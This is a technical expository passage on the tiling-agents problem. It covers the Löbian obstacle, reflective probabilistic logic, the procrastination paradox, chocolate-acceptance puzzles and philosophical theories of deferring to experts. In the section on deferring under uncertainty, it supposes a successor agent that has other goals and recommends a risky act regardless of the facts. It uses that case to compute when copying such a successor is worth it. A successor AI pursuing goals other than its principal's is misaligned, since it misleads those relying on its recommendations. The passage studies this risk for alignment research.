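In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) reached a related limit from mathematical logic. If a theory has axioms that assert its own truth and axioms that identify the program generating it, then under some mild further assumptions the theory is untrue. A self-modifying agent that can read its own code is likely to have the second kind of axiom already. Alexander also gives families of true theories that narrowly avoid this combination, so a theory can contain some self-reference and still be true.

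### Probabilities in place of proofs

In 2013, hoping to get around the Löbian obstacle with probabilities, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász drafted a logic in which a function P assigns a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about P itself. Its central rule is the reflection principle. A reader's correction to a walkthrough of *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* gives it in this form, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

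if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Suppose P assigns probability 0.3 to rain. It then assigns probability 1 to the statement that its own probability for rain lies between 0.29 and 0.31, or within any narrower interval around 0.3. But it need not assign probability 1 to the statement that this probability is exactly 0.3.

This small gap prevents a version of the liar paradox. Let G be the sentence "P assigns G a probability below 0.5". Suppose P had exact information about its own probabilities. If it gave G less than 0.5, G would be certainly true and should get 1. If it gave G 0.5 or more, G would be certainly false and should get 0. Under the reflection principle, P can give G exactly 0.5. P is then certain that this value is very close to 0.5, but uncertain which side of 0.5 it is on. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a "loophole"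 in Tarski's 1936 undefinability theorem, which says that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences.

The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that this did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle. Doing so would require a computable version of the theory and a worked account of a self-modifying agent using it. Fallenstein then showed in *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, a brief technical report mentioned in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), that the procrastination paradox also returns in probabilistic logic. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it takes almost the same form there as it does for agents that use proofs.

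The mechanism follows from the reflection principle in a few lines. Let version n wait if P assigns at least 0.99 to the sentence Lₙ, "some version after n presses the button", and press otherwise. Suppose P(Lₙ) is below 0.99 for some n.

1. If some version after n + 1 presses, then some version after n presses. So P(Lₙ₊₁) is no higher than P(Lₙ), and it too is below 0.99.
2. By the reflection principle, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(Lₙ₊₁) is below 0.99.
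3. Version n + 1 presses whenever that statement is true, so P assigns probability 1 to version n + 1 pressing.
4. If version n + 1 presses, then Lₙ is true. So P(Lₙ) is 1, which contradicts the assumption that it was below 0.99.

Therefore P(Lₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n, and every version waits. No version presses the button, although P still assigns a probability of at least 99 per cent to some version pressing it. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the derivation also works with 0.999 or even 1. The agent's uncertainty doesn't remove the circularity, because each version's confidence still comes from what the next version would do if it lacked confidence.

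*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* restates the problem using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even when that program consults the oracle too. Each version must press if the probability that a later version presses is below 1. By much the same argument as above, the only consistent answer is that, whichever version one starts from, that version or a later one presses with probability 1. But this leaves open whether any particular version presses, so the oracle's answers remain consistent even if none of them do. Here the statement "this version or a later one presses" is defined in terms of the same statement about the next version. The post notes that the proof for Christiano's logic is otherwise similar but does not need such a recursive definition.

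### Trust limited to what a finite observation could refute

Fallenstein and Soares are more hopeful about another infinite sequence of theories. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein credits this sequence to joint work with Christiano. Each theory proves only that the next is consistent, which is weaker than proving it sound but is enough for certain claims.

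Suppose a program could simulate the world, and the successor's theory proved the claim "for every time t, no disaster has happened by t" even though a disaster happens at time 500. Computing the first 500 steps would reveal the disaster, and basic arithmetic can turn any finished computation into a proof. The theory would then prove both that the disaster happens and that it doesn't, so it would be inconsistent. If A knows that the theory is consistent and proves the claim, A can conclude that the claim is true.

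The claim "somebody presses the button eventually" differs in that no finite observation can show it to be false. After 500 steps without a press, the button might still be pressed at step 501. The successor's theory could be consistent and still prove the claim when it is false, so its consistency gives A no reason to believe the claim. The limit on trust therefore excludes this claim, which is the one the procrastinating versions pass along.

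The precise rule is that trust extends to statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a program can decide ψ for any given k and ℓ. Logicians call these Π₁ statements. Fallenstein obtains the theories by adding one axiom to Peano arithmetic:

Tₙ = PA + "if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

For example, PA can check mechanically that the number 5 does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and T₅ then proves that T₆ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, this check succeeds for every number, but PA cannot prove that it always will, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. This limit avoids an inconsistency, since Fallenstein shows that T₀ would be inconsistent if PA could prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. All the theories are sound if ZFC is consistent.

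The numbering goes up, so an agent at T₇ builds a successor at T₈, and the levels never run out. Fallenstein's title calls the sequence descending, though, because the theories get weaker. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove about itself. The loss is slight, because from some point on all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength.

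### Discounted rewards

An agent that maximises expected utility over an endless future needs a target theorem of the right form before it can use these theories. Fallenstein and Soares get one by discounting. EU(o, a, t) is now the expected reward, between 0 and 1, at the t-th step after taking action a. The weights γₜ have a finite total. The discounted target theorem is

Σ γₜ · EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · EU(o, f(o), t),

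where both sums run over all future steps. It is equivalent to saying that, however far one looks ahead on either side, a's rewards so far plus the most it could still earn are at least equal to the fallback's rewards so far. If the rewards and weights are computable fractions, and so is the total of the weights, a program can check each case of this statement. One failed case would refute the whole.

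For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Suppose the fallback earns a reward of 0.5 at every step, and *a* earns nothing at the first two steps. The fallback's discounted total after two steps is 0.375. The remaining weights add up to only 0.25, so *a* cannot catch up even with perfect rewards from then on, which refutes the target theorem after two steps.

An agent using Tₙ can therefore show that if its successor proves a discounted target theorem in Tₙ₊₁, the theorem is true. A's argument for building B was missing this step. Fallenstein and Soares state that A can then justify the rewrite much as before, but they omit the full proof.

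Suppose the weights stay the same and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the step when it presses the button. Pressing now is worth 1/2, and waiting is worth at most 1/4. The statement the agent would have to prove before waiting is false, so a sound theory doesn't prove it, and the agent presses.

Discounting gets this result by changing the goal. The original agent did not care when somebody pressed the button, but an agent with these weights always does. Discounting therefore doesn't help an agent that wants something to happen eventually and has no preference about the date. Fallenstein suggested a similar restriction for reflective oracles, allowing only utility functions on which sufficiently late actions have very little effect. A participant in that discussion was unsure whether we should want this, and asked whether there is any length of time for which a wonderful civilisation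 could exist, then die out, and be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Under discounting, there is always such a length of time.

The agent also has to change its theory each time. It can approve a successor at the next level, but it cannot use this argument to keep its own code unchanged. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls designs with such endless chains "waterfalls" and counts it as a drawback that such an agent would choose a new rewrite whenever it looked at its own source. The post notes that a waterfall agent could copy an action it saw its own successor choose, if the two somehow existed side by side. That permission covers only agents further down the chain.

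The target theorem requires only that an action be no worse than the fallback. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited decision procedures, such as "satisficers", which stop once they find an option that meets some threshold. An agent that wants the best available action would need to trust that its successor will also look for the best, which the discounted target theorem does not establish.

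## Small programs that approve their own successors

The procrastinating agent had to reason about expected utilities and an endless future. Two puzzles from 2017 leave out most of this complexity. In each, a program has one simple job and must also choose its successor.

The forum user cousin_it posed one of them in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). Somebody puts one of two questions to a program A:

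- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program, B. Do you accept it as your successor?

A is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor that those programs accept says yes, and so on. Otherwise A is a "loser". A has an oracle that tells it whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a given statement, so questions about computing time don't arise.

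A can win easily by accepting chocolate and rejecting every successor, but this is too restrictive. It can also win by accepting only programs with exactly its own source code. Programmers call this quining, after the quine, a program that prints its own code. A quining program would reject a B that differed only in the name of a variable.

### Accepting only provable winners

A more flexible rule is for A to accept B exactly when PA proves that B is a winner. If PA proves only truths, every B that A accepts is a winner, and so A is one too. But A does not accept its own source code. To see why, let N be a program that always refuses chocolate, and suppose PA could prove that A is a winner.

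1. A winner accepts only winners, and N is a loser. So PA would prove that A does not accept N.
2. A accepts whatever PA proves to be a winner. So PA would prove that it has no proof of "N is a winner".
3. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one. So PA would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless PA is inconsistent.

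Anyone who trusts PA can see that A is a winner, but A rejects an exact copy of itself, which is another instance of the Löbian obstacle.

Cousin_it looked for a solution in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. Always defecting is then like refusing every successor, and cooperating only with exact copies is like quining. A third kind of program cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If two such programs meet, PA can prove that if PA proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that both cooperate, so they do.

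*Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), a companion post, argues that cooperation between agents and self-modification are the same problem. An agent cannot fully understand another agent as powerful and complex as itself, whether a stranger or its own successor. A good theory of cooperation between AIs would therefore also be a theory of stable self-modification. One reader objected that a stranger can send fake source code, whereas an agent that builds its successor knows what goal it built in. Another added that the builder can run the successor in a simulated environment and inspect it. These advantages don't remove the Löbian obstacle, since A rejects its own copy even though it has the copy's complete and genuine source code.

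### A rule that accepts everything, and its repair

The cooperative strategy carries over directly as the rule that A accepts B when PA proves "if A is a winner, then B is a winner". A now accepts itself, because PA trivially proves "if A is a winner, then A is a winner". It also accepts every program that PA proves is a winner.

But A also accepts every loser. If PA proves C, the conditional in the rule, then A accepts B. If A is also a winner, B must be a winner too, because winners accept only winners. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves C. The argument in effect uses A's acceptance of B as the evidence that B deserves it, regardless of what B does. A therefore accepts N, which refuses chocolate, so A is itself a loser.

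*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* repairs the rule by counting how soon a program can lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, in three if it accepts a program that accepts such a program, and so on. A now accepts B when PA proves that B can't lose in fewer steps than A, meaning that for every n, if A can't lose within n steps, then B can't either.

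If PA proves only truths, A is a winner:

1. A says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step.
2. Any B that A accepts can't lose sooner than A, so B can't lose in one step either.
3. A therefore accepts only programs that say yes to chocolate, which means that A can't lose within two steps.
4. It follows that B can't lose within two steps, so A can't lose within three, and so on without end.

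Program A accepts itself, since no program can lose sooner than itself. It also accepts provable winners and many modified versions of itself. The argument that led to accepting every losing program now falls short by one step. Suppose PA proves that B can't lose sooner than A, so that A accepts B. If A is safe for ten steps, then B is safe for nine, but the rule requires B to be safe for ten.

The rule counts steps in successors, not computation, so a program that runs A to completion and then refuses chocolate loses in one step. One reader mistakenly thought the rule would accept this program because it takes longer than A.

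The repaired A still can't prove that it is a winner, for the same reason as before. It only compares B with A, so its builders have to judge whether A is a good standard. A program that refused chocolate and then used the same rule would accept any program, because none can lose sooner than it does.

Wei Dai suggested another rule by email. A accepts B when PA proves that B says yes to chocolate and that B accepts only programs A would accept. A would therefore have accepted every later program in the chain. Cousin_it found a program that passes the step-counting test but fails this one, so the rules are not equivalent. Wei Dai's rule is also awkward when B is smarter than A, because B can never accept a program that A would reject, even if B has found a good reason to.

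### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) offers a different fix for the chocolate problem. Payor's "bots" are logical formulas that determine each answer, and they reason in some theory T. The first bot accepts B when T proves that every chain of accepted successors starting from B answers yes to chocolate. It can't accept itself, for the reason given above.

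Payor suspects the trouble comes from requiring A to prove too much in advance. A needs a single proof of fixed length that all later proofs, of any length, are trustworthy. It would be easier to prove that whenever a new successor comes along, there will be a proof at that time that it is safe.

To put this into the rule, call a bot "trustworthy" if it says yes to chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is trustworthy. A accepts B when T proves that B is trustworthy. We can now ask whether A is trustworthy:

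1. A says yes to chocolate.
2. If A accepts some successor, then T proves that this successor is trustworthy, because that is A's rule for accepting it.
3. The definition asks for nothing else, so A is trustworthy.

T can carry out this argument, so A accepts itself. Let G be the statement that a given successor is good by the standard in use. Under the old standard, A had to show □G → G for every possible successor, which Löb's theorem prevents. Under the new one, it only has to show □G → □G, which is trivially true.

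The definition of "trustworthy" refers to itself, but only inside the phrase "T proves that", and logicians have a standard way to construct such definitions. A commenter worried that many different properties might satisfy this definition, so that A would trust only bots that used the same one A used. The commenter withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, all these properties are provably equivalent.

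A's chain of successors still says yes to chocolate if T is sound. When A accepts B, T proves that B is trustworthy, so B really is trustworthy and says yes. The same holds for any successor B accepts, and so on along the chain. This argument goes from "T proves it" to "it is true" at every link. A never takes that step, so the repair relies on its builders to believe that T is sound.

Payor asks whether the change is just quining in disguise. Some evidence against this is that the new bot accepts the old bot and every successor the old bot accepted. But it rejects a bot that accepts a successor after finding only a proof that a proof of trustworthiness exists. To approve that bot, A would have to show □□G → □G, which T can't prove in general. Anyone who believes T is sound would consider the rejected bot harmless.

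Allowing any number of nested proofs might help, as Weaver's rule did for the lemma on the display, but Payor expects that to create new difficulties. Payor calls the result brittle and specific to this problem. It works because there happened to be room for one more "T proves that" just before the next bot's proof search. Payor credits the idea to Giles, a forum user who had proposed it 13 years earlier. On a personal website, Payor says the result is about an agent that trusts "a copy of itself to make future decisions".

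A commenter suggested accepting a small chance of failure at each generation, as long as the chances shrink fast enough. If the first successor has a 1 per cent chance of refusing chocolate, the next 0.5 per cent, the next 0.25 per cent and so on, the chance that any of them ever refuses stays below 2 per cent. Payor agreed that a realistic system may need probabilities, but asked what reason we would have to trust its probabilities about safety.

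### A harder question every round

In the chocolate problem the right answer is always yes, so a successor's intelligence makes no difference. *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* (2017) instead uses a game in which the agent answers a mathematics question each round and names a successor, which faces a harder question in the next round. The game lasts a fixed number of rounds, and the final score is the number of marks.

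For each question, the agent must determine what a given program P returns. It may use up to N computation steps, which is too few to run P but more than enough to find a proof in PA of what P returns. For instance, P might add the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time, and return "even" or "odd" depending on the total. If n is an enormous power of ten, P would take too long to run. But the total is n(n + 1)/2, and n/2 is even, so a short proof shows that P returns "even".

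A referee program marks each answer. It has enough time to run P and find out what P returns. It also checks whether a search of far fewer than N steps would have found a PA proof about P. The agent gets a mark if its answer is right or if no such proof was available, so it isn't penalized for an unfair question.

The post also requires that the agent can name itself as its successor. This excludes the descending chain of theories, which can cover any fixed number of rounds but needs a weaker agent in each successive round.

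The post's agent, A, has access to the source code of the whole game, including its own. When a question arrives, A ignores the question and runs a short search for a subprogram to do the work. For each candidate, A tries to prove what the final score would be if every version of A handed everything over to that subprogram. It then picks the candidate with the highest score it can prove. The questions are so hard, and the allowances so large, that this search uses almost none of the available steps.

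The search finds a subprogram that we can call the solver. Given P and N, the solver looks for a PA proof of what P returns, using slightly fewer than N steps. It gives the answer from the first proof it finds and names A as the successor. A game of three rounds then goes as follows:

- **Round 1.** A receives P₁ and ignores it. Its search picks the solver, with a provable score of three. The solver finds a proof that P₁ returns "even", answers "even" and names A as successor. The referee runs P₁, gets "even" and awards a mark.
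- **Round 2.** The new copy of A receives P₂, which is harder. It ignores P₂ and repeats the search, with the same result. The solver finds a proof about P₂, gives the answer and names A again. The score is now two.
- **Round 3.** Another copy of A receives P₃, runs the same search and hands P₃ to the solver. The final score is three out of three.

Before answering P₁, A has to prove that the solver will earn all three marks, even though A can't yet answer P₂ or P₃. PA is enough to prove that every version of A picks the same subprogram, because the search doesn't depend on the question. PA can also prove that the solver finds an answer in time whenever the referee's check finds that a quick proof exists.

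But A must also know that the solver's answers are right. PA alone can't establish this, because that requires assuming that whatever PA proves about these programs is true. A therefore uses PA+Con(PA), which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If PA proved a wrong answer, it would contradict itself, like the theory that missed the disaster at time 500. The added axiom rules out such a contradiction.

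### Trust or a rubber stamp?

The post calls its own solution cheating. A seems to have found a roundabout way of quining, since every version names A as its successor and never considers any other. The author suspects that people who work on tiling agents would reject the solution, but can't say which principle it breaks. The post suggests that perhaps there should be a "no meta-quining principle", but people may break that principle themselves when they try to work out the right way to make decisions in the abstract and then follow whatever they find.

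The post argues that the solution respects the Vingean principle because A doesn't have time to answer the later questions in advance. A decides in advance only which subprogram to run, and its answer is the same in every round. The author calls this "just an implementation detail" and says that nobody who could see only A's behaviour would object to it.

This defence is mathematically correct. A isn't trusting the solver blindly, because it has a general argument that the solver will be correct on every fair question, including ones A has never seen. A also isn't putting the work off like the agents with the button, since the solver answers a question in every round.

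A has good grounds for approving its successor, but only because the successor will do no new reasoning about what to trust. A and its successor both use PA+Con(PA) to choose a subprogram. Normally A couldn't trust conclusions reached in its own theory, but here it knows what the successor will conclude because it has just run the same search.

A commenter on *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* saw a more general method in this. Suppose an agent finds a statement that its earlier self proved. The earlier self may have reasoned briefly with an extra axiom that PA is sound, and then at length in PA alone. The agent can simulate the short part again, then trust the long part without repeating it, because it trusts PA. A program could then use a theorem it finds on its hard drive without the proof, provided it can reconstruct the short part.

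The same commenter thought an agent might also improve its own code in this way, as long as it can predict every use the new version makes of the extra axiom. But the new version would need that axiom to choose its own successor, and the method doesn't cover a version that chooses in ways its parent can't predict. The work could also grow out of control as every version simulates every other version. The commenter was cautiously optimistic about this, because an agent can simulate the use of an axiom without assuming it.

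### Reproducing and improving

Another comment on the post notes that A would approve some changes to its own code, such as removing an inefficiency that provably doesn't affect which solver it picks. But A could get the same score by deleting the search and handing over to a solver that simply names itself as successor. The commenter concludes that the next version of the problem should involve "nontrivial self-improvement, not just self-reproduction", but has no idea how to formalise that.

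In both puzzles, an agent that only reproduces itself already gets the best possible result. A program that says yes to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself wins. In the mathematics game, A gets full marks with the same solver in every round. The questions get harder, but the allowances are always large enough for the old solver, so a better one would earn nothing extra. A test of whether an agent trusts a smarter successor has to make the agent do worse if it only copies itself.

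Even that isn't enough if we change the mathematics game so that the old solver is too slow from round 2 onwards and the agent can discover a faster way of finding proofs only by working on P₁. A then can't fix the solver in advance, and keeping the old one would earn one mark out of three. But A could still trust the faster solver's answers, however strange its method, as long as the solver gives only answers it has proved in PA.

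The game is a real test only if the successor can also use its new abilities to choose the next successor. Suppose version 2 designs version 3 using ideas that A doesn't have, and approves the design with a proof in PA+Con(PA). A can't predict this choice by running its own short search. A would have to know that PA+Con(PA) is consistent, which an agent that reasons in PA+Con(PA) can't prove. Fallenstein's endless sequence of theories would let A approve version 2, but only if version 2 used the next theory in the sequence, so A would no longer be reproducing itself.

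## Adopting the choice of a better-informed agent under uncertainty

The agents so far have acted only on proofs, and most of their trouble came from needing to prove that a successor's conclusions are true. If A reasons with probabilities instead, it doesn't need such a proof. It can treat B's recommendation as evidence, like an instrument reading, and ask whether acting on it has a higher expected value than the best choice A could make alone.

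The following example is fictitious. Agent A can choose a risky act or a safe one. The risky act yields 1 if the world is in a good state, G, and −5 otherwise. The safe act yields 0 either way. A assigns G a probability of 0.5, so the risky act has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, and A, acting alone, would choose the safe act.

B is better informed. When G holds, B recommends the risky act with probability 0.95, and when G doesn't hold, with probability 0.05. Suppose B recommends it. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, G now has a probability of

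(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

The risky act therefore has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70, so A should copy B even without knowing how B tells the two states apart.

A hasn't examined the act, but it has a general argument about B, a statistical counterpart of the proof that B does well on every observation. This argument tolerates mistakes because A's calculation already includes the 5 per cent chance of error. A proof-based agent, by contrast, couldn't use a theorem prover that got one lemma in twenty wrong.

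### Deference and the Reflection principle

Philosophers use the term deference for matching one's opinion or choice to that of another agent regarded as better informed. They call the other agent the expert, though it need not be a person. The examples in *Deference Done Right* include highly rational agents, objective chances and one's own future opinions.

The usual rule for deferring is the Reflection principle. Let π stand for A's probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. For every statement q and every number t, Reflection requires that

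π(q | P(q) = t) = t.

The bar means "given that". If A learns that the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent, A's own probability of rain should become 70 per cent. Christiano's probabilistic logic uses a different principle, which concerns what a system knows about its own probabilities.

An agent A that satisfies Reflection for the expert's whole set of opinions at once should also be glad to let the expert decide. A would adopt those opinions on hearing them, whatever they turned out to be, and would then rank the options as the expert does.

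The principle fails when experts doubt themselves. In *Evidence*, Kevin Dorst (2016) describes three engineers who share the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois is sure that the controls don't handle smoothly, and gives a probability of 0.5 that the plane is safe. Hiedi is sure that they do, and gives 0.9. Mil suspects that they don't, but respects Hiedi's judgement and settles on 0.7. The "expert" is whoever judged the evidence correctly. At least one of the three did, but Mil doesn't know who.

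Suppose Mil now learns that 0.7 was the correct figure. Reflection implies that she should stay at 0.7. But she has also learned that Hiedi was wrong, and she had moved up to 0.7 only out of respect for Hiedi, so she should go down to 0.6.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, explain why this happens whenever an expert is "modest", meaning less than certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose B is only 70 per cent sure of being the expert. If A supposes that B is the expert, A must then be 100 per cent sure that B is the expert, but Reflection would have A adopt B's opinions, including B's 70 per cent confidence in that same claim. A cannot do both, so no agent can satisfy Reflection while leaving open that the expert is modest. A later version of Dorst's *Evidence* argues that rational people must sometimes be modest if they take disagreement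 with their peers seriously.

The philosopher Adam Elga proposed a repair called New Reflection. When A learns what the expert's opinions are, A should adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning the same thing. This gives the right answer for Mil, because a correct judge of the evidence who learned that 0.7 was correct would also move to 0.6.

New Reflection is too weak. Dorst illustrates this with a clock that has no numerals and a single hand, which can point to any of twelve positions. A quick glance only narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 2, the observer should give a probability of one third to each of 1, 2 and 3, and so two thirds to "the hand is at an odd number", even though 2 is even. The same happens at every position, so after a glance the observer should always think the wrong answer about odd and even is more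 likely.

This arrangement satisfies New Reflection, because anyone who learns exactly which opinion the glance supports can work out where the hand is, and the observer would work out the same thing if told. But a principle of deference ought to rule this arrangement out, because an agent that let the observer bet on odd or even would lose every time, while one that ignored the observer and picked a side would win half the time.

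### Trusting the expert above a threshold

Dorst's own principle replaces the exact figure with a threshold. Its simplest form, which Dorst and colleagues call Simple Trust, is

π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If A learns that the expert gives q a probability of at least 70 per cent, A should give it at least 70 per cent too. Applied to "not q", the same rule means that if A learns that the expert gives q at most 30 per cent, A should give it at most 30 per cent too.

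A modest expert can satisfy this rule because learning which side of a threshold the correct figure is on moves opinion in a known direction. If Mil learns that the figure is at least 0.7, she rules out only Lois, and her probability goes up. If she learns instead that it is at most 0.7, she rules out only Hiedi, and her probability goes down to about 0.57. If she learns both, she knows the figure is exactly 0.7, and her probability becomes 0.6, as before. Satisfying both halves of the rule therefore doesn't guarantee Reflection. Simple Trust also rules out deferring to the observer in the clock case, because when the observer gives "odd" a probability of at least two thirds, the hand is certainly at an even number, and A's probability for "odd" should be 0.

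Dorst's full principle, called Trust, extends the rule to conditional opinions, such as the expert's probability for q supposing some other statement is true. Dorst proved that in one class of models an agent trusts an expert in this sense exactly when it would want the expert to make decisions for it, and conjectured that this holds in all models. Dorst and colleagues then found a counterexample with a computer's help.

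There are three possible states, to which A gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A gamble pays 29 in the first state, and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. A's estimate of its value is −0.26, so A would turn it down. The expert's probabilities depend on the state:

| True state | Expert's probabilities for the three states | Expert's estimate of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 6.9 |
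| Second | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.6 |

The expert would accept the gamble in every state, so A doesn't want the expert to decide. But A satisfies Trust for every statement about which state is the true one. Trust applies only to the probabilities of statements, while a decision depends on estimates of quantities, such as a gamble's payoff.

Dorst and colleagues therefore extend the rule to quantities. Let X be any quantity whose value depends on the state, let E(X) be the expert's estimate of it, and let Eπ(X) be A's. The principle they call Total Trust requires, for every X and t, that

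Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

In the counterexample, the expert's estimate of the gamble is always at least 0.3. Under Total Trust, A's estimate would also have to be at least 0.3, but it is −0.26.

### The theorem on letting an expert choose

A decision problem, for Dorst and colleagues, is a finite list of options, each with a fixed payoff in every state. A strategy S follows the expert if, in each state, it picks an option with the highest expected payoff according to the expert's probabilities in that state. Their theorem is that these two conditions are equivalent:

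- A totally trusts the expert.
- In every decision problem, Eπ(S) ≥ Eπ(O) for every option O and every strategy S that follows the expert.

A totally trusts the expert exactly when, for every decision, A expects to do at least as well by letting the expert decide as by deciding alone.

One half of the proof shows that if Total Trust fails, there is a decision A would rather make itself than leave to the expert. Suppose Total Trust fails for some quantity X because A's estimate of X is only 8 given that the expert's is at least 10. Consider a choice between X and a sure payment just below 10. The expert has only finitely many possible opinions, so we can set the payment close enough to 10 that none of the expert's estimates falls in between. The expert then takes X if its estimate is at least 10 and the payment otherwise. A expects X to be worth only 8 in the cases where the expert takes it,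 so A would rather take the payment every time.

Total Trust is also equivalent to A expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than A's own on every measure of accuracy in a broad class. If A uses only squared error, a common measure, it can expect the expert to be more accurate without having Total Trust in it.

The theorem assumes that the number of possible states is finite. In the earlier paper, Dorst also assumes that consulting the expert costs nothing and that the probabilities of the states don't depend on which option the chooser takes. The theorem concerns experts whom A trusts on every subject, but most experts have a limited field. For example, we trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that the same equivalence holds for a single question, but they have proved only that if A is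 willing to let an expert make every decision on the question, A totally trusts the expert about it.

They do show that within a limited field A can trust an expert without adopting its probabilities, even if the expert has no self-doubt. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and q is true in the first two. The expert recognises the first and last states with certainty but can't tell the middle two apart, and in both of those it gives q a probability of 0.6. On hearing 0.6, A should give q a probability of 0.5, since q is true in one of the two middle states. A would still rather let the expert handle a bet on q than bet without hearing from the expert.

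The theorem is about delegating, since it compares two plans that A could make before the expert has chosen anything. When A copies, it sees the expert's choice first and can learn something from it. With only two options, this difference in timing doesn't matter, because Total Trust implies that if A learns that the expert rates X at least as highly as Y, A will rate them that way too.

With three options, it can be sensible to hand over a decision in advance but a mistake to copy the choice after seeing it. In a variation on the engineers' case, the airline can ground the plane, fly it half empty or fly it full. Given the payoffs, grounding is best if the probability of safety is below 0.65, flying full is best if it is above 0.8, and flying half empty is best in between. It makes sense for Mil to leave the decision to whoever judged the evidence correctly. But if she then learns that this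 person chose to fly half empty, she can infer that the correct figure was 0.7, so she lowers her own probability to 0.6 and should ground the plane.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the payoffs are A's own utilities and the expert contributes only its probabilities. Dorst and colleagues compare deference to giving someone power of attorney, and the attorney in their model always acts for the client. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an expert that chooses by its own utilities.

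### A small chance that B has other goals

In the fictitious example, copying B was worth 0.70. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that B has other goals and recommends the risky act whether or not G holds. B then recommends it with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96 if G holds, and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24 if it doesn't. The probability of G, given the recommendation, falls to 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.24) = 0.80. Copying is now worth 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 5 = −0.20, so A should play safe.

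| Chance that B has other goals | Probability of G after B's recommendation | Value of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 15% | 0.83 | about 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 0.65 | −1.10 |

The break-even chance is just under 15 per cent. At 20 per cent, B's recommendation is still good evidence, since it raises the probability of G from 0.5 to 0.8. But the possible loss from the risky act is five times the possible gain, so the act is worth taking only if the probability of G is at least five sixths. A can therefore reasonably move its opinion a long way towards B's and still refuse to do what B recommends.

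Making B more intelligent hardly helps. Even if B is never wrong about G when it shares A's goals, the break-even chance rises only from about 15 per cent to 20 per cent. B's knowledge of G doesn't reduce the remaining risk that B isn't trying to help.

The stakes matter much more. If the risky act could lose only 1, A should copy B unless A is certain that B has other goals, because B's recommendation would always make G more likely than not.

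A could also learn about B's goals from B's past behaviour. In this simple model, a single recommendation of the safe act would prove that B shares A's goals, since a B with other goals never recommends it. If such a B could sometimes recommend the safe act to look reliable, A would need stronger evidence.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later beliefs

In the example, A was uncertain about a fact in the world. When B is a program whose code A can read, or A's own later self, A may be uncertain about something it could in principle calculate. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the 87,653rd digit of π. We could work out the digit by thinking for long enough, but not how an unseen coin landed. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about what follows from a reasoner's beliefs, because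 it requires the reasoner to be at least as sure of any consequence of those beliefs as of the beliefs themselves, even if nobody has worked out the consequence yet.

Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI constructed an algorithm that handles this kind of uncertainty. Each day it assigns probabilities to sentences of a formal language, while a slow deductive process supplies it with newly proved theorems. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.4 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 40 cents. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy a program can generate reasonably quickly (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

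Two results about the inductor's later beliefs follow from this test. The first is that today's probability for a sentence approximately equals the probability the inductor expects to give it later. Suppose the inductor kept pricing sentences at 40 cents when their price a month later was predictably 70 cents. A trader could buy today, sell in a month, and repeat this without end. The test rules out such a strategy, so the gap between today's price and the expected later price must close.

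The second result is the self-trust property. Roughly, for any probability p,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

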